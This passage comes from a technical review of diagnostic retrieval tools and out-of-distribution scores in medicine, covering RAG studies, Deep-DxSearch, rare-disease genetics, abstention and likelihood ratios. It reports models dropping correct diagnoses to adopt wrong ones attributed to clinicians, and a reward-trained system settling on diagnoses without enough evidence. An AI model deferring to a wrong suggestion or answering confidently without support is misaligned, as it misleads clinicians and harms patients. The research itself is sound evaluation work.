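| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

The bottom row comes closest to a case with no useful record. Llama covered 46.7% of the facts in that row from its own knowledge, but only 39.4% when it had 16 passages that did not mention them. GPT-4o's coverage fell much less. The top two rows need more caution because a model that covers a fact is also more likely to cite a passage for it, so the grouping favours the top row.

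In a differential diagnosis, the model might therefore omit the right disease because all the retrieved patients have something else, even though it would have named that disease without retrieval. The clinician cannot see the omission in a fluent, well-referenced answer. Kim and colleagues did not measure how confident the answers sounded, but their design did not require the model to tell the reader when all 16 passages were irrelevant.

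### Better searches and an evidence filter

Kim and colleagues then tried two existing remedies together. With query reformulation, the model first answers the question without retrieval, and the program uses that answer and its reasoning as the search query. This helps because a passage about the likely disease may have few words in common with the patient's story. With evidence filtering, a second model checks each retrieved passage and discards those that do not help answer the question. The researchers trained this filter on 3,200 of the annotators' relevance judgments. If the filter rejects every passage, the main model answers without them.

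That last rule matters most when no close record exists, because it keeps poor matches out of the model's input. Detectors that check the distances before the model answers could do the same. If the screen doesn't show that the rule was applied, the clinician may think that earlier cases support an answer that came entirely from the model's own knowledge.

The researchers tested the remedies on 1,278 published cases from the JAMA Clinical Challenges series, each with four answer options. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

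| Model | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1 | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.5 | 64.8 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 71.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 84.4 |

The remedies helped the weaker models most. GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the study, scored five points lower with ordinary retrieval than with none, and the remedies recovered four of those points. On a separate set of 2,374 examination questions, the two best of nine models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, each scored about one point lower with the improved retrieval than with none. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned most of what textbooks and articles contain, so the retrieved passages add little and can still mislead.

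That explanation would not apply in the same way to a hospital's own patient records, which a model is unlikely to have seen in training. A developer can measure the effect of retrieval on local cases by running the same model with and without it, and should repeat the comparison after changing the model, the search method or the library.

Even with the remedies, some searches found nothing relevant. Annotators checked the first eight passages retrieved for each of 27 of the published cases. They found no relevant passage for five cases with ordinary retrieval and for six with the improved version. In the improved version, 36.3% of the cited passages were still irrelevant.

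Query reformulation can go wrong when the model's first answer is wrong. In one case, a child had ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne bacterial infection, but the model's first answer favoured parvovirus B19. The reformulated search therefore targeted parvovirus and returned nothing about ehrlichiosis. When a case has no good match, this kind of search could return apparently good evidence for the wrong disease.

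In a more practical test, the models wrote differentials without answer options, using the notes of 2,019 dermatology consultations at Yale New Haven hospitals. With both remedies, Llama-3.1-8B's first suggestion matched a documented diagnosis 10.5 percentage points more often than without retrieval. But in a blinded review of 40 of these consultations, the differentials missed a severe or urgent documented diagnosis in six cases, with or without retrieval. The review therefore gives no evidence that retrieval protects against such omissions, though 40 cases are too few to rule out a difference.

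None of these tests removed the patient's diagnosis from the library. The 31% of questions without a relevant passage are no substitute for such a test, because Kim and colleagues report how completely the models covered each missing fact. They did not aim to test whether a model detects that the whole search has failed.

### Naming a disease that the library lacks

A language model also has the advantage that it can suggest any disease it learned about in training. If a hospital's library has no patient with ehrlichiosis, the model may still suggest it for a child with a fever and a tick bite. It can also search elsewhere when the first search fails.

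MultiDx combines four lists of suspected diseases, drawn from a web search, the patient's case alone, similar earlier cases, and similar steps of reasoning in those cases. It counts how many lists include each disease, then compares the leading candidates with the patient's findings. Deng and colleagues tested it on 300 published case reports, using DeepSeek-R1 throughout and blocking websites that might contain the answers. MultiDx ranked the right diagnosis first in 42.0% of cases, compared with 36.0% for DeepSeek-R1 alone, and among the first ten in 61.7%, compared with 44.2%.

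Most of that gain seems to come from searching the web, since a general web-research program running on the same model reached 41.6% and 60.2%. The vote could work against a disease that the library lacks. If only the web search finds the right disease, that disease appears on one list out of four, while the two lists built from earlier cases may agree on a wrong one. The model can overrule the vote in the final comparison, so the diagnosis depends heavily on how well it makes that comparison.

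Deep-DxSearch can search its patient records up to three times, changing the list of findings each time. It can also look up disease profiles and search medical literature. Zheng and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many courses of action and a scoring rule favours the better ones. For patient-record searches, the system gained 0.5 if a retrieved patient had the right diagnosis and lost 0.1 for each search, up to a total of 0.3. This part of the score was zero if the system changed fewer than two findings between consecutive searches.

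During training, the share of cases in which at least one of the first 20 retrieved patients had the right diagnosis rose from 25.8% to 60.4%. A poor query can therefore make it seem that the library has no close records, so it is worth searching again before concluding that it has none. Even after training, none of the 20 records had the right diagnosis for about 40% of patients.

The training gave the system no credit for recognising those cases. Its instructions required it to finish with a diagnosis, and breaking the required format reduced the whole score to zero. Three physicians reviewed 108 of its failures on rare diseases and attributed about 31 of them to settling on a diagnosis without enough evidence. A developer who wants the system to report that no stored patient fits would have to include that answer in the instructions and reward it when it is true.

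### Removing the most similar patients

Zheng and colleagues tested whether Deep-DxSearch depended on near-duplicates of the test patients. For each test patient, they removed every library record above a similarity limit, then lowered the limit in steps. This comes close to creating cases with no similar record in the library. The table shows how often the first diagnosis was correct in three collections of rare-disease cases.

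| Records removed | Library remaining | MIMIC-IV hospital records | RareArena | RareBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 34.9% | 31.9% | 71.4% |
| Similarity above 0.90 | 98.8% | 33.0% | 30.4% | 64.3% |
| Similarity above 0.80 | 90.9% | 29.5% | 27.4% | 60.2% |
| Similarity above 0.70 | 44.0% | 22.6% | 23.4% | 56.3% |

The figures for rare diseases do not fully support Zheng and colleagues' claims that the first removals had a negligible effect and that the system is robust down to a limit of 0.80. On RareBench, accuracy fell by seven points after 1.2% of the library was removed. RareBench supplied only about 70 test patients, so seven points is about five people, but accuracy on the two larger collections also fell at every step. With the limit at 0.80, accuracy on each had fallen by about five points, roughly a seventh of its original level, although more than 90% of the library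 remained. A few very similar patients seem to matter a good deal for rare diseases.

Accuracy fell less for common diseases at first. Removing records with similarity above 0.80 lowered it by 2.6 to 3.2 points in the three collections of common cases. In the harshest version of the test, which measured similarity with a different encoder and left about a fifth of the library, accuracy on the rare hospital cases fell to 15.8%, less than half its starting level.

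The experiment removed records by similarity rather than diagnosis, so less similar patients with the same disease could stay in the library, along with the disease's written profile and literature about it. The system could still reach the right answer from those sources, which may be why accuracy did not fall further. A direct test would delete the records of every patient with the diagnosis, then the disease profile as well. It would record whether the system named the disease anyway, chose a wrong one or reported that nothing fitted, because accuracy alone cannot distinguish the last two outcomes.

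### Physicians with and without Deep-DxSearch

In a separate study, three physicians diagnosed 150 cases, 100 of them rare. Their average accuracy was 45.6% unaided, 60.9% with DeepSeek-R1, which had no access to the library, and 69.1% with Deep-DxSearch. Accuracy therefore rose by about 15 points with a capable language model alone and by 23.5 points with Deep-DxSearch. The eight-point difference between the two systems cannot all be attributed to retrieval, because they also differ in their underlying models and training.

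The physicians rated Deep-DxSearch higher than DeepSeek-R1 for transparency (4.2 against 3.3 out of 5). They rated it lower for time efficiency (2.0 against 4.0) because reviewing the retrieved evidence took time. A hurried clinician may miss a record's poor fit if it is apparent only from the record's text.

Fifty of the cases came from a hospital whose records the researchers had kept out of the system's training. On these, accuracy rose from 44.0% to 67.3%. This is encouraging for use in new hospitals, but patients there can still have a close match in the library. The results are not broken down by whether a patient had a close match, and accuracy can rise on average even if wrong suggestions led physicians away from the right answer in some cases.

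### Eighteen diagnoses in 376 unsolved cases

A study published in *NEJM AI* in June 2026 tested a language model, o3 Deep Research, on patients whom specialists had failed to diagnose. OpenAI, which did the work with Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard University, describes it in *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026). For each patient, the model received a coded list of findings, basic details such as age, sometimes clinicians' notes, and a table of genetic variants, usually with data from both parents. It had to propose the most plausible genetic cause and justify it with evidence. It did not compare the patients with a library of similar cases.

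Before applying the method to unsolved cases, the researchers tested it on solved ones, running it twice on each. It found the correct gene and variant both times in 48 of 51 cases in one set and in 45 of 57 neuromuscular cases in another.

| Group | Cases diagnosed | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Early psychosis | 2 of 15 | 13.3% |
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 10 of 100 | 10.0% |
| Neuromuscular disease | 4 of 61 | 6.6% |
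| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 2 of 200 | 1.0% |
| All groups | 18 of 376 | 4.8% |

Seven of the 18 diagnoses were rediscoveries. Someone outside the research team had already made them, but they were missing from the records the team reviewed. The other 11, or 2.9% of the cases, were new. The rediscoveries are still useful evidence about the model because it reached the right answer without having it in the file.

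The model suggested that one child with early psychosis was missing a piece of chromosome 22, although the variant table did not list the deletion. It connected a run of poor-quality readings on that chromosome with the child's heart, immune and developmental problems, and further sequencing confirmed the deletion. A search for the nearest stored patient would have needed an earlier patient with the same combination of findings to suggest this diagnosis.

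OpenAI lists scientific literature among the evidence the model combined, and the model's name refers to a tool that searches the web, but the company does not describe the searches. It also does not say how many proposals reviewers rejected, and it acknowledges that the researchers did not measure the false-positive workload. At least two team members reviewed each candidate. If every case had produced one candidate, that would mean 752 individual reviews, or about 42 for each of the 18 diagnoses, though the true number could be higher or lower. ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) reports that the model took six to 10 minutes per case, which is probably the smaller share of the work.

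The model also produced confidence scores for its answers. In the solved cases, the average score, using the lower one from the repeated runs, was 85.6 when the model was consistently correct and 42.1 when it was wrong or could not answer. A low score may therefore flag a doubtful answer even when its text sounds as certain as that of a correct one. The scores were not calibrated, so 85.6 does not mean an 85.6% chance of being right, but they helped reviewers decide which candidates to examine first.

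For a clinic without such a team, the safeguards matter as much as the yield. A proposal became a diagnosis only after experts reviewed the evidence, classified the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, and obtained confirmation from a certified laboratory. A disease that a model names but the library lacks is also a hypothesis, to be tested in much the same way.

### Whether models decline to answer

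If neither the library nor the model's own knowledge supports a diagnosis, the model's output should state this. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which models with insufficient information often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

*ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,035 diagnostic cases. The models answered 76.9% correctly when they had a list of possible answers and 57.0% when they had to name the disease themselves. The second figure may be too high, because physicians who checked a sample confirmed only 68.7% of the matches that the automatic scorer had accepted. The lists always included the right diagnosis. Poorly matched retrieved cases also give the model a list of candidates, but the right diagnosis may be missing from it. According to Fang and colleagues, another 2026 benchmark tests this situation directly by removing the correct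 option from medical questions.

Fang and colleagues then gave the models a wrong diagnosis and asked them to reconsider. The diagnosis was attributed to experienced clinicians in one condition and to neighbours without medical training in the other. The researchers added no new findings and explicitly allowed the models to abstain. Models that had started with the right diagnosis switched to a wrong one more often than they abstained, and many adopted the suggested disease. Every model's final accuracy was lower with the clinicians' advice than with the neighbours', by between 4.6 and 38.2 points. Some of that difference came from other changes in wording. When the researchers changed only the description of the source, GPT-5-mini scored 71.8% after the neighbours' advice and 64.9% after the clinicians'.

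These experiments did not involve retrieval, but a retrieved case with an expert-confirmed diagnosis resembles the clinicians' advice and could have a similar influence, even when the case is a poor match. In another experiment, which resembles a vote among five neighbouring cases, the models read that some of five clinicians favoured the right diagnosis and the rest a wrong one. Accuracy rose with the number who favoured the right diagnosis, even when the majority stayed the same. If retrieved cases work the same way, four distant records with the same wrong diagnosis would be more misleading than one. The models tested were mostly small or medium-sized, and GPT-5-mini ran with minimal reasoning, so the strongest current models may be harder to mislead.

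To recognise a poor match, a model must also detect the finding that separates two similar patients. *SUP-MIMIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with intensive-care records. It paired a patient who had a given disease with a similar patient who did not, and asked models whether each had it. The two patients in each pair were closer than three-quarters of the pairs in which both patients had the disease, so a tool that relied on distance would treat them as an excellent match. GPT-4o gave the right answer for both patients in 37% of pairs and Llama-3.3-70B in 20%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

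Yu and colleagues also paired patients who had the same disease but looked very different, as happens when one has an unusual form of it. None of the 13 models reached 53% accuracy on these patients. The models tended to reject the disease when the patient did not fit the usual pattern. They could only answer yes or no, and a wrong "no" rules out a disease that the patient has. Abstaining would leave the diagnosis open and alert the clinician that the evidence was insufficient.

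## Measuring whether the closest record is close enough

A tool can warn about a missing match, or abstain, only if some score separates patients with a useful match in the library from those without one. With most available scores, a tool can easily reject a query unrelated to its field, but it does much worse when the patient's disease is missing from the library and resembles one that is there.

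### Distance and local density

The simplest score is the distance from the query case to its kth nearest record:

kth-neighbour score = d₍ₖ₎, where d₍₁₎ ≤ d₍₂₎ ≤ d₍₃₎ … are the distances to the records in order

The best k depends on the data. *MahaVar* (2026) tested six values from 1 to 50 on everyday photographs and chose 3. *Catalyst* (2026) averages the distances to all k neighbours instead. Both versions distinguish between the two children who had the same 4 to 1 vote for diagnosis A.

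The search already computes this score, using only the library. Its weakness in rare disease is the choice of k. With k = 5, a child who closely matches the only record of a disease gets a poor score, because the other four neighbours have different diseases. Setting k = 1 avoids this, but a single hub record can then make a poor match look good.

The same distance can also mean different things in different parts of the library. A score based on local density corrects for this:

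relative distance = d₍ₖ₎ of the query ÷ average d₍ₖ₎ of its k nearest records

Suppose the query lies 0.50 from its kth neighbour. If the neighbouring records typically lie 0.25 from their own kth neighbours, the relative distance is 2, and the query is unusually isolated. If they typically lie 0.50 from theirs, the relative distance is 1, which is normal for that region. The developer has to compute d₍ₖ₎ for every record in advance, excluding other photographs of the same patient because they would make the library look denser than it is.

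The correction can hide a poor match where records are sparse. Suppose a disease has only one record, and the nearest other record is 0.90 away from it. With k = 1, a query 0.80 from the disease's record gets a relative distance of 0.89 (0.80/0.90), which looks normal even though 0.80 may be a poor match.

### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance compares the query with the average record for each diagnosis and takes account of how widely records normally spread:

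Mahalanobis score = smallest value, over all diagnoses d, of (z − μ_d)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_d)

Here z is the query's embedding, μ_d is the average embedding for diagnosis d, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the records vary in each direction and how the directions vary together. If the directions are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to a sum of squared differences, each divided by the variance in that direction. If the variance is 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, a query 2 units from the average in the first direction scores 4/4 = 1, while a query 2 units away in the second scores 4/0.25 = 16, because ordinary patients rarely differ that much in the second direction.

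The score needs diagnostic labels and a lot of data. For an embedding of 512 numbers, Σ has 131,328 distinct entries, and three photographs of a rare disorder are too few to estimate them. Developers usually pool all diagnoses to estimate one matrix, which assumes that every disease varies in the same way. If a disease has two distinct forms, its average may lie between them and resemble neither. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations found the score brittle in some settings.

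*A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a variant called relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the query's distance to the average of all records. This reduces the influence of features that make a case unusual but do not make it a worse fit for any particular diagnosis.

*MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) needs no labels. It trains a small network to compress and rebuild the embeddings of ordinary cases. The residual r is the difference between the original embedding and the rebuilt one, and the score is rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r, where Σ is now the covariance of the residuals. An error raises the score most in directions where the network's errors are usually very small.

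### Agreement and energy

Agreement among neighbours is the share of the k nearest records that have the most common diagnosis. It was 80% for both children in the earlier example, so it cannot replace distance. It is useful when a query lies between several well-represented diseases. In a rare-disease library, though, low agreement is often unavoidable. If each disorder has three photographs, agreement among five neighbours cannot exceed 60%, even for a perfect match.

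NNGuide, which *MahaVar* also tested, adjusts a classifier's confidence in the query using the query's average similarity to its neighbours, giving more weight to neighbours that the classifier scores confidently. According to *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), this improves detection of cases close to the known classes but weakens detection of unrelated ones.

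An energy score uses the raw scores that a classifier produces before converting them to shares:

energy = −log(sum of exp(score of d) over all diagnoses d)

Lower energy means a better overall fit. One patient had raw scores of 9, 8 and 6, and another had 3, 2 and 0. Their softmax shares were identical, but their energies are −9.35 and −3.35, because energy depends on the overall level of the scores.

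Energy can be misleading when a tool covers many diagnoses. If a tool gives each of 1,000 diagnoses a mediocre score of 3, the energy is −9.91, which is lower than for the patient with one score of 9. Developers should therefore also check the highest raw score. Neither measure is reliable unless the classifier was trained in a way that makes raw scores comparable between patients.

### An Oxford test with near misses

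Developers can also train a separate detector to recognise cases outside the tool's scope, as D-Score's developers did. The main difficulty is finding training examples that resemble the out-of-scope cases the tool will receive.

In *Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025), Shankar, Wong and colleagues studied this at Oxford with questions about women's health. Their system would answer only questions that its obstetrics and gynaecology guidelines could support. ChatGPT wrote 2.6 million in-scope questions from those guidelines, and clinicians checked a subset.

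The researchers trained a small network to output an energy for each question. During training, part of the penalty for each pair of questions was, in simplified form:

penalty = log(1 + exp(energy of in-scope question − energy of out-of-scope question + margin))

The penalty is small only when the in-scope question has clearly lower energy. This score was compared with a classifier trained on the same kinds of examples and with a nearest-neighbour score using five neighbours.

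The unrelated questions came from a general medical question set and a general-knowledge one. For the near misses, which were harder, a language model kept the structure and purpose of each in-scope question but replaced its terms with equivalents from another specialty. For example, "uterus" became "prostate", and CA-125, a blood marker associated with ovarian cancer, became PSA, a marker for prostate cancer.

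| Score | AUROC, unrelated questions | AUROC, near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | above 0.998 | 0.855 |
| Trained classifier | above 0.98 | 0.949 |
| Trained energy score | above 0.98 | 0.961 |

Nearest-neighbour distance was almost perfect on unrelated questions, slightly better than either trained score, but it fell well behind on near misses. With the threshold the researchers had set on validation questions, its average error rate on near misses was over 42%, compared with 50% for guessing. Its AUROC of 0.855 would normally allow an error rate closer to 23%, so the threshold was probably poorly set for these questions.

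The energy score outperformed the distance score partly because its network was trained on synthetic near misses made by the same procedure as those in the test. The network could learn what those substitutions look like, whereas the distance score had no such training. A score trained without near misses reached an AUROC of only about 0.58 on them. The paper's abstract describes particular types of training example as not essential, which is hard to reconcile with that result. Clinicians' real out-of-scope questions will differ from the synthetic ones in ways that nobody has yet measured.

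Training only on near misses had the opposite effect, and the resulting scores did badly on unrelated questions. Plain distance already handles those, so a sensible design would use distance to reject unrelated questions and a trained score to detect near misses. Even the energy score isn't reliable enough to use alone. With its threshold set to classify about 95% of one group correctly, it misclassified 23.5% of the other.

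### Why near misses matter most in diagnosis

A facial matching tool can dangerously mislead a clinician when a child's disorder is missing from its library but resembles one that is included. The suggested diagnosis is then plausible, and it could lead to the wrong genetic test or treatment. Such cases are also likely to be common, because clinicians choose a tool that seems relevant to the patient. Software is less necessary for detecting clearly unsuitable queries, such as a photograph of a rash, because clinicians can easily recognise these themselves.

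An overall AUROC can hide poor detection of near misses. Because AUROC is calculated over pairs of in-scope and out-of-scope cases, its value for a mix of out-of-scope cases is the average for each kind, weighted by the number of cases. The distance score has an AUROC of 0.998 for unrelated cases and 0.855 for near misses. An equal mix gives 0.927, close to the 0.926 that Shankar and colleagues report for their mixed test. If nine in ten cases were unrelated, the figure would rise to 0.984 with no improvement on near misses. A buyer should therefore ask for the near-miss result separately.

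### Benchmarks in medical images

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 scores that work on an already trained network, using 14 data sets of tissue images, surgical video and brain scans. The scores' rankings on everyday photographs did not carry over to these medical images, so developers should not choose a score just because it leads a general leaderboard.

Di Salvo and colleagues used part of that collection, along with chest X-rays and skin lesions, to compare nine scores. Four of them give a good picture of the results, shown here as AUROC:

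| Cases to detect | Classifier confidence | kth neighbour | Mahalanobis | MaRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells imaged on other scanners | 0.467 | 0.909 | 0.926 | 0.934 |
| Cells from other cancers or species | 0.489 | 0.801 | 0.838 | 0.834 |
| Cell images from unrelated medical uses | 0.627 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| Children's chest X-rays, when adults' are normal | 0.716 | 0.906 | 0.931 | 0.940 |
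| Moles and melanomas, when other skin lesions are normal | 0.490 | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.592 |

Results differ little between the three embedding-based scores and far more between kinds of case. The skin result is the most worrying for a retrieval tool. It corresponds to a library without moles or melanomas, and using the scores to identify these lesions as outside the library was barely better than guessing. The training set had only 1,535 images of varied lesions, and the encoder was general-purpose, so a specialised encoder might do better. Still, a dermatology tool should not depend on one of these scores until its developers have tested the score on lesions that the library lacks.

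The scores also detected a change of scanner more easily than a change of cancer type or species. A sudden rise in warnings at a hospital may therefore come from new equipment rather than unusual patients.

Another method, in *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025), estimates how probable an embedding is under a model of ordinary cases. It separated unrelated images from ordinary ones perfectly and reached an average AUROC of 0.902 on closer images. That is higher than the corresponding result for tumour cells, but the data sets differ, so the method itself may not be better.

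All of these studies tested image networks, not complete retrieval tools. The cases they treated as normal came from the same source as the training data, and some of those could also lack a close record.

### Uncommon diseases in gut biopsies

In biopsies of the stomach and colon, the ten most common findings account for about 90% of cases. In *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics*, Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues (2024) asked whether software could detect the uncommon diseases in the other 10% without training on any examples of them. Their collection included 56 of these diseases.

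The researchers used 1,973 slides with common findings and 200 with uncommon ones from the Charité hospital in Berlin. They divided each slide into patches, scored every patch, and averaged the highest-scoring 10% to score the slide. Averaging all the patches would dilute the effect of a tumour that occupies only a small part of the biopsy.

One approach computed an embedding for each patch and measured its distance to patches with common findings. The other, called outlier exposure, trained a network to distinguish common findings from tissue of other organs, such as kidney, liver and prostate, which stood in for uncommon disease.

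| Approach | Stomach, AUROC | Colon, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Best distance-based method | 0.950 | 0.898 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.950 | 0.910 |

Outlier exposure barely outperformed distance in the stomach and beat it by about one point in the colon. The Oxford energy score outperformed distance by much more, but its training examples closely matched the test cases. Tissue from other organs is a cruder substitute for an unknown disease, but a hospital can collect it without guessing what the disease will look like.

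Cancers received high scores with either organ. The method missed pseudomelanosis coli, a harmless brown discoloration, and intestinal spirochaetosis, a thin line of bacteria along the surface of the colon. It also did poorly on two forms of colitis that cause very slight changes. Pathologists often need special stains for spirochaetosis and these forms of colitis, so the ordinary slide may not contain enough information for any score to detect them.

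On slides from a Munich hospital, which used a different scanner, the AUROC was 0.945 for the stomach and 0.859 for the colon. The Munich colon slides included 12 cases of collagenous colitis, one of the subtle forms, compared with four in Berlin. Harder cases may therefore explain part of the drop in AUROC.

Dippel and colleagues also estimated how much work the method could save. With a threshold that caught 95% of uncommon stomach diseases, it cleared 72.9% of the slides with common findings. If 100 of 1,000 stomach biopsies had an uncommon disease, the method would flag 95 of them and miss five. It would also flag 244 of the 900 common cases and clear the other 656. About 28% of the flagged biopsies would have an uncommon disease.

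With a stricter threshold, the method caught all 100 uncommon stomach diseases in the test and still cleared 36.2% of the common cases. For the colon, it cleared only 4.2% of common cases. These results don't support the paper's suggestion that up to a third of biopsies with common findings could be diagnosed automatically without risk of missing a less frequent disease, because the researchers set the threshold on the same 100 cases. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, no misses in 100 cases would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%.

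For a retrieval tool, this kind of flag means the biopsy does not look like a common finding. The library may still contain an excellent match for the uncommon disease, so the next step is to search it and measure the distance to the closest record.

### Same-disease and random pairs

A distance such as 0.82 means little unless we know how often it occurs with and without a true match. To work this out for groups of patients in GestaltMatcher, Kušíková, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two novel cases with PIGQ-CDG*, repeatedly drew groups with the same disorder and groups at random, and calculated the average distance within each. A threshold of 0.909 separated the two kinds of group best, correctly classifying 86.2% of same-disorder groups and 79.2% of random ones.

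They then examined seven photographs of four patients with a very rare disorder caused by changes in the *PIGQ* gene. In 63.6% of the samples from these patients, the average distance fell below the limit, so the faces resembled one another as a group. But when the researchers searched among 7,459 photographs of other disorders, the best match between two *PIGQ* patients ranked only 43rd. The most frequent matches in the top 30 came from a group of related disorders. That could help a geneticist find the right area, but a list of 30 would not include the exact diagnosis.

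The limit fails for individual searches because it accepts too many unrelated records. About 20.8% of the random groups fell below 0.909. If the same share of single photographs fell below it, a search would return about 1,550 accidental matches among the 7,459. The real number could well be higher, since single distances vary more than averages.

Mak, Klinkhammer and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-driven genotype–epigenotype–phenotype approaches to resolve challenges in syndrome diagnostics*, used a similar method to decide whether two groups of patients have different syndromes. With a distance limit of 0.901, they correctly identified 91.1% of different-syndrome comparisons and 88.5% of same-syndrome comparisons in validation data. They also took the starting probability into account. A distance above the limit raises a 50% chance of different syndromes to 89%, but raises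 a 10% chance only to 47%.

A tool for individual patients needs distances from individual searches. The developer can search for each test patient twice, once with the patient's diagnosis in the library and once after removing every record of it, and compare the nearest distances. Hypothetical results might look like this, assuming that the library covers the diseases of 70% of the patients who come to the clinic:

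| Nearest distance | Diagnosis in library | Diagnosis removed | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the library covers the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 40% | 5% | 8 | 95% |
| 0.60 to 0.75 | 45% | 45% | 1 | 70% |
| Above 0.75 | 15% | 50% | 0.3 | 41% |

The likelihood ratio is the first percentage divided by the second. Multiplying it by the starting odds, here 70 to 30, gives the new odds. In the middle band, the distance provides no information. The tool can rank another disease first even when the library contains the correct one, so the last column is not the probability that the top suggestion is right.

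### Why a small p-value is not a high probability

Tools that match coded findings can compare a patient's score with scores for random findings. Phenomizer, a search program for inherited diseases, does this with a p-value:

p = share of random sets, with the same number of findings, that match the disease at least as well as the patient does

This puts patients with three findings and patients with ten on a common scale. It also adjusts for diseases with long descriptions, which match many patients by chance.

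A patient can match a disease with a p-value of 0.001 and still probably not have it. Suppose 50,000 patients visit genetics clinics and 10 of them have disease X. Eight of those 10 match X well enough to reach p = 0.001. Among the other 49,990 patients, one in 1,000, or about 50, match it equally well by chance. Of the roughly 58 patients with this result, eight have disease X, so the chance that any one of them has it is about 14%, not 99.9%.

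The true figure may be much lower, because real patients do not have random sets of findings. Developmental delay, seizures and low muscle tone often occur together, so patients with many other disorders will match a disease that has all three. If 1% of patients without disease X reached the same score, there would be 500 false matches and the probability of disease X would fall to 1.6%, although the p-value would still be 0.001.

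Searching many diseases also produces matches by chance. In a library of 8,000 diseases, a random set of findings will on average reach p = 0.001 for eight of them. Programs can correct for the number of comparisons, but the corrected p-value still measures how unlikely a match this close would be if the findings were random, not the probability that the patient has the disease.

### Likelihood ratios for findings

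LIRICAL, another program for inherited diseases, estimates the probability of disease more directly. For each finding it uses:

likelihood ratio = frequency of the finding in patients with the disease ÷ its frequency in patients without it

The program multiplies the starting odds of a disease by the ratio for each finding. Suppose a disease affects one in 5,000 of a clinic's patients, so the starting odds are 1 to 4,999. Coloboma occurs in 60% of patients with the disease and 3% of others, a ratio of 20. A particular heart defect occurs in 50% of patients with the disease and 1% of others, a ratio of 50. If a child has both, the odds of the disease rise to 1,000 to 4,999, a probability of about 17%.

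Now suppose that 80% of patients with the disease have hearing loss, compared with 2% of others, and this child hears normally. The ratio for normal hearing is 20%/98%, or 0.20, and the probability falls to about 4%. A simple count of shared findings would ignore this evidence against the disease.

This method can also show that nothing in the library fits, because each disease has its own probability and all of them can be low, unlike softmax shares, which always add up to 1. But the frequencies for a very rare disease may come from only a handful of published patients. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that findings occur independently within each group, so if two findings usually occur together, the program counts much of the same evidence twice.

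In an earlier evaluation cited by *Integration of EpiSign, facial phenotyping, and likelihood ratio interpretation of clinical abnormalities*, LIRICAL placed the correct diagnosis among its top three suggestions for 92.9% of 262 inherited diseases. The average probability it gave was 67.3%.

Free-text notes rarely come with such frequencies. Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, tested a substitute for them on diagnoses written by language models. They gave a separate model the description of a case and measured how predictable each suggested diagnosis was as the next text. Across 392 published cases, this score separated correct from incorrect suggestions with an AUROC of 0.666. Correct diagnoses usually scored better than the average incorrect one for the same patient, but not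 reliably better than the best-scoring incorrect one. The score is therefore too weak to serve as a warning by itself.

### A weak facial match and a genetic variant

Even a weak match can be useful when it agrees with evidence from another source. In the *EpiSign* report's *ARID1B* case, a one-year-old boy had developmental delay, low muscle tone and feeding difficulties. Sequencing found a change in *ARID1B* that neither parent had. Changes of this type in the gene are usually harmless, and the laboratory initially classified this one as a variant of uncertain significance, with a 67.5% probability of causing disease.

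The boy's FaceMatch result showed only a mild similarity, but it became informative once the clinicians restricted the search to genes that sequencing had flagged. This left 67 reference patients, and a smaller group produces fewer accidental matches. If one unrelated person in 1,000 looked this similar, a library of 5,000 people would contain about five accidental matches. Among 67 people, the chance of at least one would be about 6.5%.

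The clinicians also found a chemical pattern on the boy's DNA that is typical of a group of disorders including the one caused by *ARID1B*. LIRICAL gave the gene a probability of 96%. The final probability that the variant caused disease was 97.5%, which changed its classification to likely pathogenic.

The facial match contributed only part of that increase. The laboratory's scoring system starts from a probability of 10%, and each supporting item of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.08. Going from 67.5% to 97.5% takes four such steps. One came from the facial results, one from the DNA pattern, one from new guidance on how much weight to give a computer prediction the laboratory already had, and one from a general criterion for variants of this type. Without the facial results, the probability would have been 94.9%, still above the 90% required for "likely pathogenic".

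LIRICAL's 96% should not count as further independent evidence, because the program used the same variant and some of the same clinical features. The restricted search also depends on sequencing to find the right gene. If sequencing had missed it, one of the 67 reference patients would still have been the closest match.

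## Deciding when to warn, withhold an answer or allow for a missing diagnosis

Turning a score such as distance or energy into a warning requires a cut-off. The best cut-off depends on the share of patients whose diagnosis is missing from the library, so a hospital should estimate that share first.

### How often the diagnosis is absent

Suppose a library holds 10,000 cases, one per patient, and 400 of its diagnoses occur only once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 for the problem of unseen species, gives the chance that the next patient has a new diagnosis:

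estimated share with an absent diagnosis = diagnoses seen exactly once ÷ number of cases = 400/10,000 = 4%

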